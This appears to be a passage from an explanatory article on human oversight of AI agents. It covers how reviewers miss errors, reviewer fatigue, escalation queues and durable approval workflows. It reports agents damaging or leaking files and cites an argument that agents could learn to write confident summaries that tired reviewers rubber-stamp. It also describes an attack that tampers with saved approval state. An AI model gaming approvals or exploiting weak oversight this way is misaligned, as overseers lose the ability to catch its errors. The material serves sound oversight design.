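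Missing information may be especially hard to find, even for software. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. In each of the seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so combining the systems might also produce many unfounded objections.

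A report can make some omissions visible by listing what the agent looked for but could not find, and what it assumed instead. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies asked for such a list. Someone still has to check that the list is complete. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this check, which tests whether monitoring software can find important choices the user never saw and point to the evidence for them.

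### Reviewing effects instead of commands

Coding agents often ask people to approve a command without showing what it will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or having flaws that could allow this. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without reviewing them, and in 31, the approval prompt contained too little information for a sound decision. A few reports fall into both groups.

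A clearer prompt could have helped directly only in the 31 cases, because people who have switched prompts off will not see it. More people might leave prompts on if they were asked less often.

In the reports that recorded when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since people can't report damage they haven't found. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a permanent loss, such as deleted files with no backup or a leaked password.

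Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted, and makes one decision about the actual effects instead of predicting the effects of many commands. The agent can also inspect and reverse its own changes. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents corrected the side effects in eight. In the other three, the agents took the changes to be part of the task and left them for the user to judge. A person would probably find those three difficult too, and the agents' results don't show how many a person would catch.

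Holding back changes works only until something leaves the system. A purchasing agent could fill suppliers' online baskets all week and present them together on Friday, provided the prices last until then. But it could not take back an email that revealed the firm's budget. YoloFS cannot undo the leak of a secret either, so it asks for permission before an agent reads a sensitive file.

### When the agent has a job title

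The way a firm describes an agent may affect how carefully people check its work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave finance and human resources managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing errors. They told some managers that the drafts came from an AI tool, others that they came from an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in each group, and the final analysis covered 813 managers.

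The description made no significant difference to any main outcome across the whole sample, but it had effects among managers whose firms already list AI agents on organisational or workflow charts, about 23% of those surveyed. When the documents were attributed to ALEX-3, these managers' review score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, and they assigned themselves about nine percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents.

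This result is tentative because the subgroup had only about 60 managers per description, and firms that list agents on their charts may differ from others in many ways. Wiles and colleagues checked AI use, industry and company size, and none of these produced the same pattern. Boston Consulting Group, where several of the researchers work, summarized the study in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026). The summary reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but does not mention the subgroup. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* correctly notes that the title barely mattered for most managers.

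Managers in the subgroup also requested a second review more often when they thought an AI employee had written the drafts (about 72%, up from 50%). Wiles told HCAMag that they were "kicking it down the road", which may be a little unfair. The experiment rewarded managers for requesting a review when they had missed more than half the errors and penalised them for requesting one otherwise. Managers in the subgroup caught fewer errors when they thought the drafts came from an AI employee, but their requests also matched their actual performance better.

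Managers at firms with no agents on their organisation charts caught only 42% of the errors when they believed they were checking an AI tool's work. This figure is less publicised but matters more for most firms, and avoiding job titles for agents would not improve it.

### How attention and skill decline

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. If the purchasing agent recommends a supplier, the manager may look for reasons to agree instead of comparing suppliers independently.

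Reviewers also become less vigilant when checking rarely turns up problems. One user told Dissanayake and colleagues about checking the system's work at first, then deciding, "I can offload this." Frequent requests also tire reviewers, an effect that *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models. An approval rate alone doesn't measure vigilance, since the 93% acceptance rate in Claude Code could reflect good proposals, inattentive users or both.

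Skill fades more slowly, but a manager who hasn't chosen timber for a year may no longer recognise a poor choice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, because the machine takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them the unusual cases that need those skills most.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train on them, agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. This is plausible, but the paper is an argument built on earlier research and doesn't measure the loop.

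Some of its evidence also comes from studies of different activities, including one on brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Long-term decline can't explain all the poor reviewing in the experiments. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers worked for only about 20 minutes, and with the short description they approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Missing information is a simpler explanation, and a firm can fix it sooner. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants had plenty of information and still missed errors, so better screens won't be enough.

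### Planted errors, rotation and separate roles

Of the many remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose, planting errors has the most direct evidence as a way of measuring attention. It means adding known mistakes to an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Anthropic applied the method to a coding agent by planting dangerous commands. Neither experiment shows that people become more careful when they know some errors are planted, so the evidence supports using the method to measure attention more than to improve it.

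A small firm would also learn slowly from planted orders. Suppose someone plants three bad orders among the manager's 29 each month. A manager who catches 80% of bad orders would still miss at least one of the three in about half of all months, so the firm could conclude little from a single miss. It would need to combine results from several months. The harness would have to stop any planted order that the manager approves before it reaches a supplier.

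EduPanel's experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a test that plants obvious mistakes would overestimate the reviewer's ability to catch errors. The planted errors should include omissions, such as a missing delivery date. Even then, nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble real ones, as Litvak acknowledges about the errors in the psychology papers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse this kind of monitoring to judge staff performance.

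Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Mitchell and colleagues take the idea from research on fatigue and automation and report no trial with agents. The fall in the radiologists' accuracy during the morning is some reason to limit long sessions, but it doesn't show that rotation would help. Changing reviewers partway through a long run could even do harm, because a new reviewer doesn't know what the agent did earlier and could more easily miss a cumulative violation. Changing them between runs would avoid this. The manager could also buy the timber personally for one week each quarter to keep their skills.

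Separating roles means the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work. This idea comes from general research on oversight, and the evidence for it with agents is indirect at best. The furniture maker's manager wants production to continue, which is a reason to approve a doubtful order. The bookkeeper has less reason to approve it, but probably knows less about timber. Adding a second reviewer can also make it unclear who is responsible, so Wiles recommends naming one person who answers for each agent's mistakes.

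The evidence for all these remedies has a wider weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and much of the remaining literature is conceptual. Reviewers who are affected by the outcome may check more carefully than volunteers in an experiment, or less carefully after months of uneventful work.

Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Experiments have found that asking people to do this can reduce overreliance on AI advice, though they may dislike it. The experiments involved advice on single decisions, which is simpler than a month of an agent's work, but a large purchase is similar to a single decision. Before opening a timber request, the manager could write down the quantity the workshop needs and a reasonable price, then compare both with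 the request.

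## Sharing one person's attention among many agents

Careful review takes time, and a person who oversees several agents has to divide their time among them. Suppose twenty agents each ask three questions an hour, and each question takes two minutes to answer. Answering them all would take 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 minutes every hour, twice the time one person has.

If each agent stops when it has a question, the queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting agent asks nothing new. Instead, the agents spend more time waiting. One person can give 30 two-minute answers an hour, or 1.5 for each of 20 agents. If each agent needs an answer after every 20 minutes of work, it will work for only half of each hour.

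Delays become serious well before the person runs out of time. Questions arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so several can pile up while the person is busy with one. For the simplest standard queue, in which new questions keep arriving at the same average rate however many are waiting:

average time to an answer = 1 / (answers possible per hour − questions per hour)

If the person can answer 30 questions an hour and the agents ask 24, the formula gives a wait of 1/(30 − 24) = 1/6 of an hour, or 10 minutes. If the agents ask 28.5 questions an hour, the wait is 1/(30 − 28.5) = 1/1.5 of an hour, or 40 minutes. Agents therefore wait four times as long when the number of questions rises by less than a fifth. The formula assumes the person does nothing but answer questions, so real waits may well be longer.

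Clearer questions help for the same reason. If better wording cuts the average time spent on an answer from two minutes to one and a half, the person can give 40 answers an hour. At 28.5 questions an hour, the average wait for an answer falls from 40 minutes to about five.

### Searching, working or asking

Agents can also shorten the queue by finding some answers themselves. Wang and colleagues model the choice between finding an answer and asking for it, in a group of agents that share one person. Each agent has one task, such as buying hinges, and lacks one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. It also has work that doesn't depend on the fact, such as comparing prices. The agent finishes its task once it has done this work and has the fact.

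Time passes in short periods, and each period has four steps:

1. A central controller, which makes the decisions for all the agents, chooses whether to send the person a new question.
2. The person is available with probability a. If available, they answer one waiting question, which need not be the oldest.
3. Each agent searches past records, does one unit of its other work, or waits. It cannot search and work in the same period.
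4. An answer or a successful search supplies the missing fact. If a search succeeds while the agent's question is still waiting, the agent withdraws the question.

The controller is designed to keep the total penalty low. Each unfinished task adds its delay weight w every period, and w is higher for urgent tasks. A search adds c, sending a question adds κ because it interrupts the person, and an answer adds η because it takes the person's time. A question withdrawn before it is answered therefore adds κ but not η.

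Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because the fact may not be in the records at all. Let p be the probability that the records contain it, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The numerator is the probability that the fact is there, k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches fail, whether or not the fact is there. If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If all earlier searches have failed, the second has a 21% chance, the third 14% and the fifth only 4%.

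Wang and colleagues use these values for an agent that has no other work. A period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. When the agent should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the person:

| Cost of sending a question | When the agent should ask |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | Immediately |
| 3 | After one failed search |
| 8 | After three failed searches |
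| 60 | After six failed searches |

After asking, the agent should keep searching whenever the person is unavailable, until five searches have failed. A successful search at that stage saves 3, made up of 1 for the answer and 2 for an average wait of two periods. The fifth search has a 4.3% chance of success, so it saves 0.13 on average, more than the 0.1 it uses. The sixth would save only 0.07. An agent that hasn't yet asked should still make the sixth search if a question uses 60, because a success would save that 60 as well.

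### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

An agent with plenty of other work might seem to have less reason to bother anyone. In fact, the other work can be a reason to ask sooner. Suppose that a period of delay, a question and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The records contain the fact with probability 0.5, and one search always finds it if it is there. The model then gives these expected costs:

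| Agent's situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One unit of other work, but no searching after it asks | 3.60 | 4.00 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses no working time by searching for an answer. If it has prices to compare, searching delays that work, whereas the manager can answer a question while the agent compares them. Asking first is then slightly more efficient, but it raises from 50% to 75% the probability that the manager has to answer.

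The last row shows why it matters that agents can withdraw questions. If asking means giving up the search, the agent does better to search first and ask only if the search fails. If it can keep searching after it asks, asking early is a precaution with little downside.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a firm shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they ask questions. That is sound advice, though the saving in this example is about 1% and depends on how the firm values interruptions. If sending a question cost 2 instead of 1, the agent would do best to search first in all three situations.

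### Why no fixed priority score is optimal

A person with several questions waiting could score each one by its urgency and the chance that the agent will find the answer, and always take the highest. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated from each task separately always leads to the right choice. Their example has three tasks, a person who is always available, and searches that find a fact at the first attempt if the records contain it.

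| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, at an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.135 for B first. When C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, at an expected total cost of 7.36, compared with 7.65 for A first and 7.86 for C first.

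If the person answers A first, B and C will probably both still need answers afterwards. If the person answers B while A's agent searches, that agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free for C. Although A and B haven't changed, a fixed score would have to rank A above B in one case and below it in the other.

The wrong order is less than 1% worse than the right one with two tasks and about 4% worse with three, so a manager with a few questions waiting can start with the most urgent.

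### The pairwise price of attention

Calculating the best plan exactly is practical only for small groups, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then combine the results. For two tasks i and j, they define the pairwise price of attention as:

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

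Vᵢⱼ is the lowest expected cost when tasks i and j share one person, and Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the lowest expected costs when each task has its own person. The price is the extra expected cost of sharing.

Suppose the manager is available half the time, and two agents are stuck until the manager answers them. Delay costs 4 per period for one task and 1 for the other. The manager should first answer the agent whose delay costs more. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of 1 per period, so the pairwise price is 2.

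If a third blocked task that loses 0.5 per period of delay joins them, it adds a pairwise loss of 1 with each of the other two, and the total rises to 4. This total is exact, because the second task waits two extra periods and loses 1 in each, while the third waits four and loses 0.5 in each. When agents can still search, the sum of the pairwise losses is only an approximation.

In each period, the controller chooses the plan with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future loss. The estimate includes every pairwise term, so it rises when a question would delay other agents and falls when a search may leave the person free.

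Wang and colleagues tested this method on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, for which they could also calculate the best possible plan.

| Method | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using pairwise prices instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise prices | 0.07% | – |
| Best choice for each task, ignoring the others | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
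| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18% to 31% over simple rules come mostly from choosing sensibly between searching and asking a question in each task. Accounting for the effect on other agents adds only about 1% with three or four tasks, but 12% with 48. For someone who runs three agents, a calculation that ignores this effect is probably good enough.

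How much any of this helps also depends on how often the person is available. Always asking about the most urgent task did 6% worse than the optimum when the person was always available, but 60% worse when they were available a quarter of the time.

### A trial with language models, and the model's limits

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol carry out groups of four purchasing tasks. In each task, an agent had to choose from four suppliers the cheapest one that could meet an unstated delivery limit. A search returned six documents, which included outdated drafts, requirements for other purchases and, sometimes, the real limit. A script simulated the person, and the method being tested determined when each agent should search, work or ask.

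The agents made all 640 supplier choices correctly, recognised the real limit in all 91 sets of documents that contained it, and rejected the other 276 sets. When searches were expensive and the person was always available, pairwise prices saved nothing compared with either treating each task separately or always asking. When searches were still expensive but the person was available a quarter of the time, they saved 11.2% compared with treating each task separately. With only ten groups of tasks, that saving could be due to chance, but it is close to the 9.4% that the model predicts.

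The trial provides little evidence about whether ordinary business records are this easy to interpret, because the researchers wrote the documents so that each search had a clear result. The model also treats every successful search and every human answer as correct, although the experiments on reviewers showed that people make many mistakes even when they have the relevant facts.

The controller also needs estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available. Wrong estimates usually did little harm in the simulations. The average cost was at most 0.74% above the optimum, but in the worst case, when the estimate of the person's availability was too low, it was 10.3% above. A small firm could start with rough estimates and correct them from its own records.

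A bigger limitation for everyday purchasing is that agents in the model never act on a guess. An agent would search or ask even when buying a €40 box of screws that it could easily exchange, so the model is better suited to decisions where a wrong guess is expensive.

### When more escalation makes review less safe

Wang and colleagues' model assumes that a person's fiftieth answer of the day is as good as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* instead simulates a reviewer who gets less reliable as requests accumulate. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Most are difficult to classify, and some disguise a dangerous command.

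Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score run without review, and the rest go to the reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly with probability:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their attention declines. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Their reliability then falls to 60% by the 45th review and 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

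Lowering the score at which actions need review lets the reviewer see some dangerous actions that would otherwise have run automatically. It also sends them more harmless ones, which leave less attention for later requests. Beyond a certain point, the lost attention outweighs the benefit of seeing more dangerous actions.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the reviewer sees everything |
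|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation's fatigue effect is assumed, not measured in people, and the paper states that the safety peak follows from that assumption, so these percentages are not targets for a real firm. With a capacity of 125 or more, escalating everything would be safest under the same formula. The formula also leaves out rest, so the reviewer never recovers, and it treats a fresh reviewer as perfect.

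The paper's evidence on disagreement about risk is also simulated, with a language model playing three raters with different attitudes. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The "pragmatic" rater considered 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Human raters might agree more or less. One person labeled which actions count as dangerous, so a different judge could also change the safest share.

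The model is still useful as a warning against unnecessary escalations. Reviewing the furniture maker's 29 large orders over a month is unlikely to tire the manager. But if the agent also asked about every box of screws, the manager might read the timber orders less carefully.

### How many agents people run at once

Most people who use agents don't yet supervise many at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how many Codex agents people ran at once in the week before 11 June 2026. Among users outside OpenAI, 67.4% of those with business accounts never ran more than one at a time, and neither did 63.9% of those with personal accounts. Most of the rest in both groups never ran more than two.

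Among OpenAI's own staff, by contrast, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week. These figures are each person's peak for the week, and an overlap of 30 seconds was enough to count, so someone who reached five may usually have run far fewer.

Running times also varied greatly. The median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, the combined time recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Johnston and colleagues don't regard OpenAI's staff as typical, because they can use the tools without limits and know them well. The demand on a person also depends on more than the number of agents, since one agent with vague instructions may ask more questions than five with clear ones.

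Anthropic's staff provide more direct evidence about attention, although they are no more typical. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which combines company records with 17 interviews, reports that by August agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The agents' hours leave out waits of more than 30 minutes, and the employees' hours assume a 40-hour week, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary.

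Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. An overloaded queue could explain this, but so could users who had gone to lunch or who didn't need the results soon.

In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This gap is important because in Wang and colleagues' model, waiting counts as a loss only if it delays something valuable. The furniture maker loses nothing if its purchasing agent waits all morning and the hinges still arrive on time.

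The amount of text that agents produce is stronger evidence of a limit. At 250 words a minute, reading a week's output from their own agents would take marketing staff about 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, finance staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Some of that output may be code or working notes that nobody needs to read in full, but engineers clearly have to choose what to check.

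People at Anthropic now use a larger share of their interactive Claude sessions to manage agents, for example by writing instructions for them or building tools to monitor them. That share rose from 10% to 22%. An automatic classifier estimated these figures from 2,000 one-line session summaries, so they reflect how people used Claude and may not match how they divided their working day.

### Batching and triage

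A manager can limit interruptions by answering requests in batches. Suppose the manager gets 12 requests a day, each takes two minutes to answer, and returning to other work afterward takes five. Answering them one at a time takes 12 × (2 + 5) = 84 minutes. Answering them in two sessions of six takes 12 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 34 minutes.

Batching requests into sessions makes agents wait. If the sessions are four hours apart and requests arrive evenly between them, the average wait is two hours. That is acceptable for an agent with two hours of other work, but not for one holding a timber quote that expires in 40 minutes. A sensible rule is to interrupt the manager only when waiting would do real harm, and to save other requests for the next session.

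Wang and colleagues model a person who answers one question at a time and is no more likely to be available just after answering one, so their model doesn't cover sessions like these. They do suggest that questions should be ready when a session starts. An agent could therefore submit its question before the session, even while still searching for the answer, and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. Agents that ask the same thing could also share one answer. If three agents need to know whether the workshop is closed in August, the manager should see that question once.

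Large batches may bring back fatigue. Under the assumed formula with a capacity of 25, a reviewer who goes through 40 requests in one sitting would be 70% reliable on the last one. Shorter sessions would help if reviewers recover between them, which seems likely, although the simulation doesn't include recovery.

Triage means deciding which requests a person should see first, and the agents' wording is a poor guide to urgency. One engineer quoted by Hochstein compared an agent's request to one from someone who wants a juice box opened but sounds as alarmed as someone with a bleeding finger. Hochstein relates this to older research on automation, which found that a good team member needs some idea of what the rest of the team is doing. An agent with information only about its own task can't tell whether the person is dealing with something more urgent.

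To rank requests, the harness could instead ask each agent for its deadline, what happens if the deadline passes, and what other work the agent can do meanwhile. The time needed to answer matters too. Suppose a timber approval takes six minutes and each hour of delay costs €60, while a hinge question takes one minute and each hour of delay costs €30. Answering the timber request first costs €9.50 in delays (€6 for the timber and €3.50 for the hinges). Answering the hinge question first costs €7.50 (€0.50 for the hinges and €7 for the timber). Without fixed deadlines, the manager should start with the request that has the highest cost of delay per minute of attention.

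Some Anthropic employees have tried using one agent to sort the requests of other agents. OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company that Wang and colleagues mention, can adjust when its customer-service agents escalate if few staff are available. Either method can keep an important request from the person who should see it. A firm can reduce this risk by exempting irreversible actions from any change in the escalation threshold, and by sending every request to a person after a set maximum wait, whatever its rank.

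## Pausing, continuing and resuming while an answer is awaited

However well someone orders the queue, some answers take days. Suppose that at 18:10 on Friday 19 June the furniture maker's agent wants to order 40 oak boards for €2,600. The order is above the €2,000 limit, the manager has gone home, and the supplier's quote lasts until 17:00 on Monday. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The permission check holds the order. The harness saves a checkpoint, a record from which the work can later resume. It contains the exact order, the agent's progress and the open question.
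2. The harness stores the facts the manager will need, then sends a notification. AWS recommends this sequence because the full context is usually too long for the notification itself.
3. The agent's process shuts down for the weekend.
4. At 08:40 on Monday the manager approves. The harness uses the request's ID to find the checkpoint and loads it.
5. The harness checks that the approval still fits the facts, sends the order and records the supplier's confirmation.

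### Saving the agent's place

The checkpoint has to be in durable storage, such as a database, because a restart on Sunday would erase anything held only in memory. Keeping the process running all weekend instead is unreliable. In AWS's AgentCore service, for example, a process that only waits for a reviewer can fail to respond to health checks, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes of failed checks.

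LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the state under a thread ID when it pauses, then waits indefinitely. Resuming with the same ID restores that state, but using a new one starts an empty run, so the harness needs the original ID to continue the work.

The checkpoint should also contain the order itself. If the model writes the order again on Monday, the quantity or supplier may differ from what the manager approved. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a safer method for agents that write code to call their tools. The system stores the pending call with its arguments, and after approval it runs the same code again and makes that call.

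### Why a resumed step can order twice

When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it restarts the whole step from the beginning, including anything the step did before asking. If one step orders €150 of varnish and then asks about the oak, it orders the varnish again when the manager says yes.

A designer can prevent this by putting the varnish order after the question or in a separate step. The designer can also make the action idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "awaiting approval" is idempotent, but adding a new line to the order list isn't. Cloudflare's system logs completed calls, so when the code runs again, it gets the logged result of the varnish order instead of placing another order.

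Restarting can also mix up answers, because LangGraph matches them to questions by position. Suppose a step first asks whether the workshop closes in August (yes) and then whether to buy the oak (no). If the stock figures have changed and the restarted step skips the first question, the oak question comes first and receives the "yes". Each step should ask its questions in the same order every time.

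Crashes cause a harder problem. *Durable Agent Workflows Need Idempotency Before They Need Checkpoints* gives the example of a refund that succeeds just before the program crashes, so the program never saves a record of it. When the program restarts, its records look the same as if the refund had failed. More frequent checkpoints shorten the time between the refund and the record but can't eliminate it, because the two are in different systems.

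The usual remedy is for the harness to give the oak order a unique reference number, save the number before sending anything, and reuse it on every retry. A supplier that recognises the number returns the original confirmation instead of shipping another 40 boards. If the supplier doesn't support this, the harness can search the supplier's list of recent orders before trying again, and ask the manager if the list doesn't show whether the order went through.

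### Approvals that go stale

The manager's approval was reasonable given the facts in the request, but those facts may have changed by Monday. The oak may cost €2,900, or a colleague may have bought some by phone. Similarly, the files that a coding agent wants to change may have been edited while it waited for an answer.

Binding the approval to the exact action solves part of the problem. The harness computes a digest, a short code that changes if any detail of the order changes, and stores it with the approval. Before sending the order, it computes the digest again and stops if the two differ. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its *Multi Round-Trip Requests* recommends a similar digest for saved state, together with the user's identity and a short expiry.

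The saved state passes through software that could alter it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a saved request to delete three files, still awaiting confirmation. An attacker changes "step 1" to "step 2" and substitutes another file, and the tool resumes as if the user had already agreed. A cryptographic seal on the saved state lets the tool detect the change.

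Binding can't detect changes in the world, so the harness also needs to check again just before it acts:

| What happens before the order goes out | Protection |
|---|---|
| The agent changes 40 boards to 60 | Digest of the approved order |
| The supplier raises the price | New price check |
| A colleague buys oak on Saturday | New check of stock and open orders |
| The supplier's website is down until Thursday | Expiry of the approval |
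| The harness resends the order after a crash | Unique reference number |

A short expiry suits a question that someone answers in minutes, but it would make a weekend request useless. It helps to set one limit on how long the question stays open and another on how long the answer stays valid. The oak question can stay open until the quote ends at 17:00 on Monday, while an approval might count for only an hour after the manager gives it.

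Checking again can also produce too many questions. If the price rises by €10 and the harness asks again, the price may change again before the manager replies. Körbächer points out that nothing in MCP stops a tool from asking forever, and recommends limiting the number of rounds. The harness would do better to request approval from the start for "40 oak boards, at most €2,700, delivered by 3 July". The manager then approves a range, and the harness asks again only if the offer falls outside it.

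### When nobody answers

If Monday passes without a reply, the agent has four options.

| Option | When it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | Delay costs little and the offer stays open | Work stalls without anyone noticing |
| Ask someone else | Another person has the authority and knows enough | They approve without understanding the order |
| Take a safe default | One outcome does little harm | Doing nothing may also be harmful |
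| Continue on a stated assumption | A fact is missing and the work can be undone | The agent has to redo work |

AWS treats waiting indefinitely as a design mistake. It recommends a time limit, after which the system notifies a second reviewer, escalates to management or falls back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. Blocking is sensible for an unusual payment but less clearly safe for an order of hinges, because the workshop stops without them. The manager should choose the default for each kind of order in advance, because a time-out that forces an agent to improvise can go badly, as it did with the Electric Elves.

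It is better to time reminders and escalations by counting back from the deadline. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after 4 hours and escalates to a manager after 24. For the oak, that means 22:10 on Friday and 18:10 on Saturday, when nobody is at work. Counting only working hours, at eight a day, would move the escalation to Wednesday evening, two days after the quote ends. Reminding the manager at 09:00 on Monday and asking the firm's owner at 13:00 would leave four hours to decide.

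Silence is also different from refusal. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) distinguishes three responses to a question: the user accepts, declines, or dismisses it without choosing, for example by closing the window. After a refusal the tool might offer an alternative, but after a dismissal it can ask again later. A message that nobody opened over a weekend is even weaker evidence of what the manager wants than a dismissal.

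### Continuing on a guess

An agent that is missing a fact can sometimes carry on as if it had the answer. Let p be the probability that its guess is right, r the cost of redoing work if the guess is wrong, and w the cost of waiting. Continuing costs nothing extra when the guess is right and r when it is wrong, so its average cost is (1 − p) × r. Waiting always costs w. The agent should therefore continue when:

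(1 − p)r < w, and the work can be undone

Suppose the agent also asks on Friday whether August's chairs will be oak or beech. It estimates from past orders that the chance of oak is 0.7. If it assumes oak, it can spend ten hours over the weekend comparing suppliers and drafting orders, but it will have to redo four hours of that work if the answer is beech. Continuing wastes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 hours on average and waiting wastes all 10, so the agent should continue, which saves 8.8 hours on average.

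In this case the agent should continue even if the guess is almost certainly wrong, because six of the ten hours go to screws, varnish and other things that don't depend on the wood. When r is larger than w, the agent should continue only if p is above 1 − w/r, which has the same form as the escalation threshold. If all ten hours depended on the wood and cleaning up took another four, r would be 14 and p would have to exceed 1 − 10/14, or about 0.29.

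A firm can easily set r too low by leaving out the manager's time. Suppose a wrong guess also takes the manager an hour to sort out, and the firm values that hour as much as 30 hours of the agent's work. Then r is 34, and the expected loss from continuing is 0.3 × 34 = 10.2, slightly more than the loss from waiting. When the two are this close, the agent's own estimate of p is too unreliable to decide between them. The loss from waiting can also be close to zero, for instance if nobody needs the drafts before Wednesday.

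The condition about undoing the work matters because the formula has no sensible r for a mistake that nobody can reverse, so the agent can draft ten orders for oak but shouldn't send them. The agent also can't substitute a guess for permission. Even if it is 99% sure that the manager would approve the €2,600 order, the firm's rule requires the manager to approve it.

The agent should state its assumption where the manager will see it and list the work that depends on it, for example, "Assumed oak for the August chairs; drafts 4 to 9 depend on this." If the manager answers "beech", the harness can then discard those six drafts and keep the rest.

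### What current tools provide

**Workflow approvals.** In Cloudflare's workflow system, an approval can stay open for months or years without keeping an agent running, and the designer can set a time limit. The designer still has to decide who may approve, what happens when the limit passes and how reminders reach people. In Cloudflare's sample code, the reminder and the escalation only write a line to a log.

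In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's server can request information from the user by sending an elicitation request through the client, which is the agent's software. The request can present a simple form with text, numbers, yes/no answers or choices from a list. For passwords and payments, the server must instead send the user to a web page, so that these details don't pass through the client.

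Before the version of 28 July 2026, the server asked its question while the original call stayed open. Now the server ends the call with a result marked "input required", and the client gets the answer and resends the original request with any saved state. A different copy of the server can finish the job, so nothing has to stay running while the user thinks. But Körbächer notes that the server's code now restarts from the top on each retry. This creates the same risk of repeated actions as in LangGraph.

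Cloudflare expects elicitation to take minutes. For longer jobs, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension that gives each job a durable ID and lets the client check on it later. Every question in a job has its own key, and servers should ignore a second answer to the same key. This would help if the manager and the owner both replied about the oak. A job can have a limited lifetime, after which the server may delete it. One of the examples sets this to an hour, which would be far too short for a question asked on Friday evening.

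MCP leaves what the user sees and any reminders to the designer, and a server can't assume that an answer will ever come. The recommended expiry and digest limit the reuse of saved state but don't rule it out, so a server that places orders has to keep its own record of which approvals it has used.

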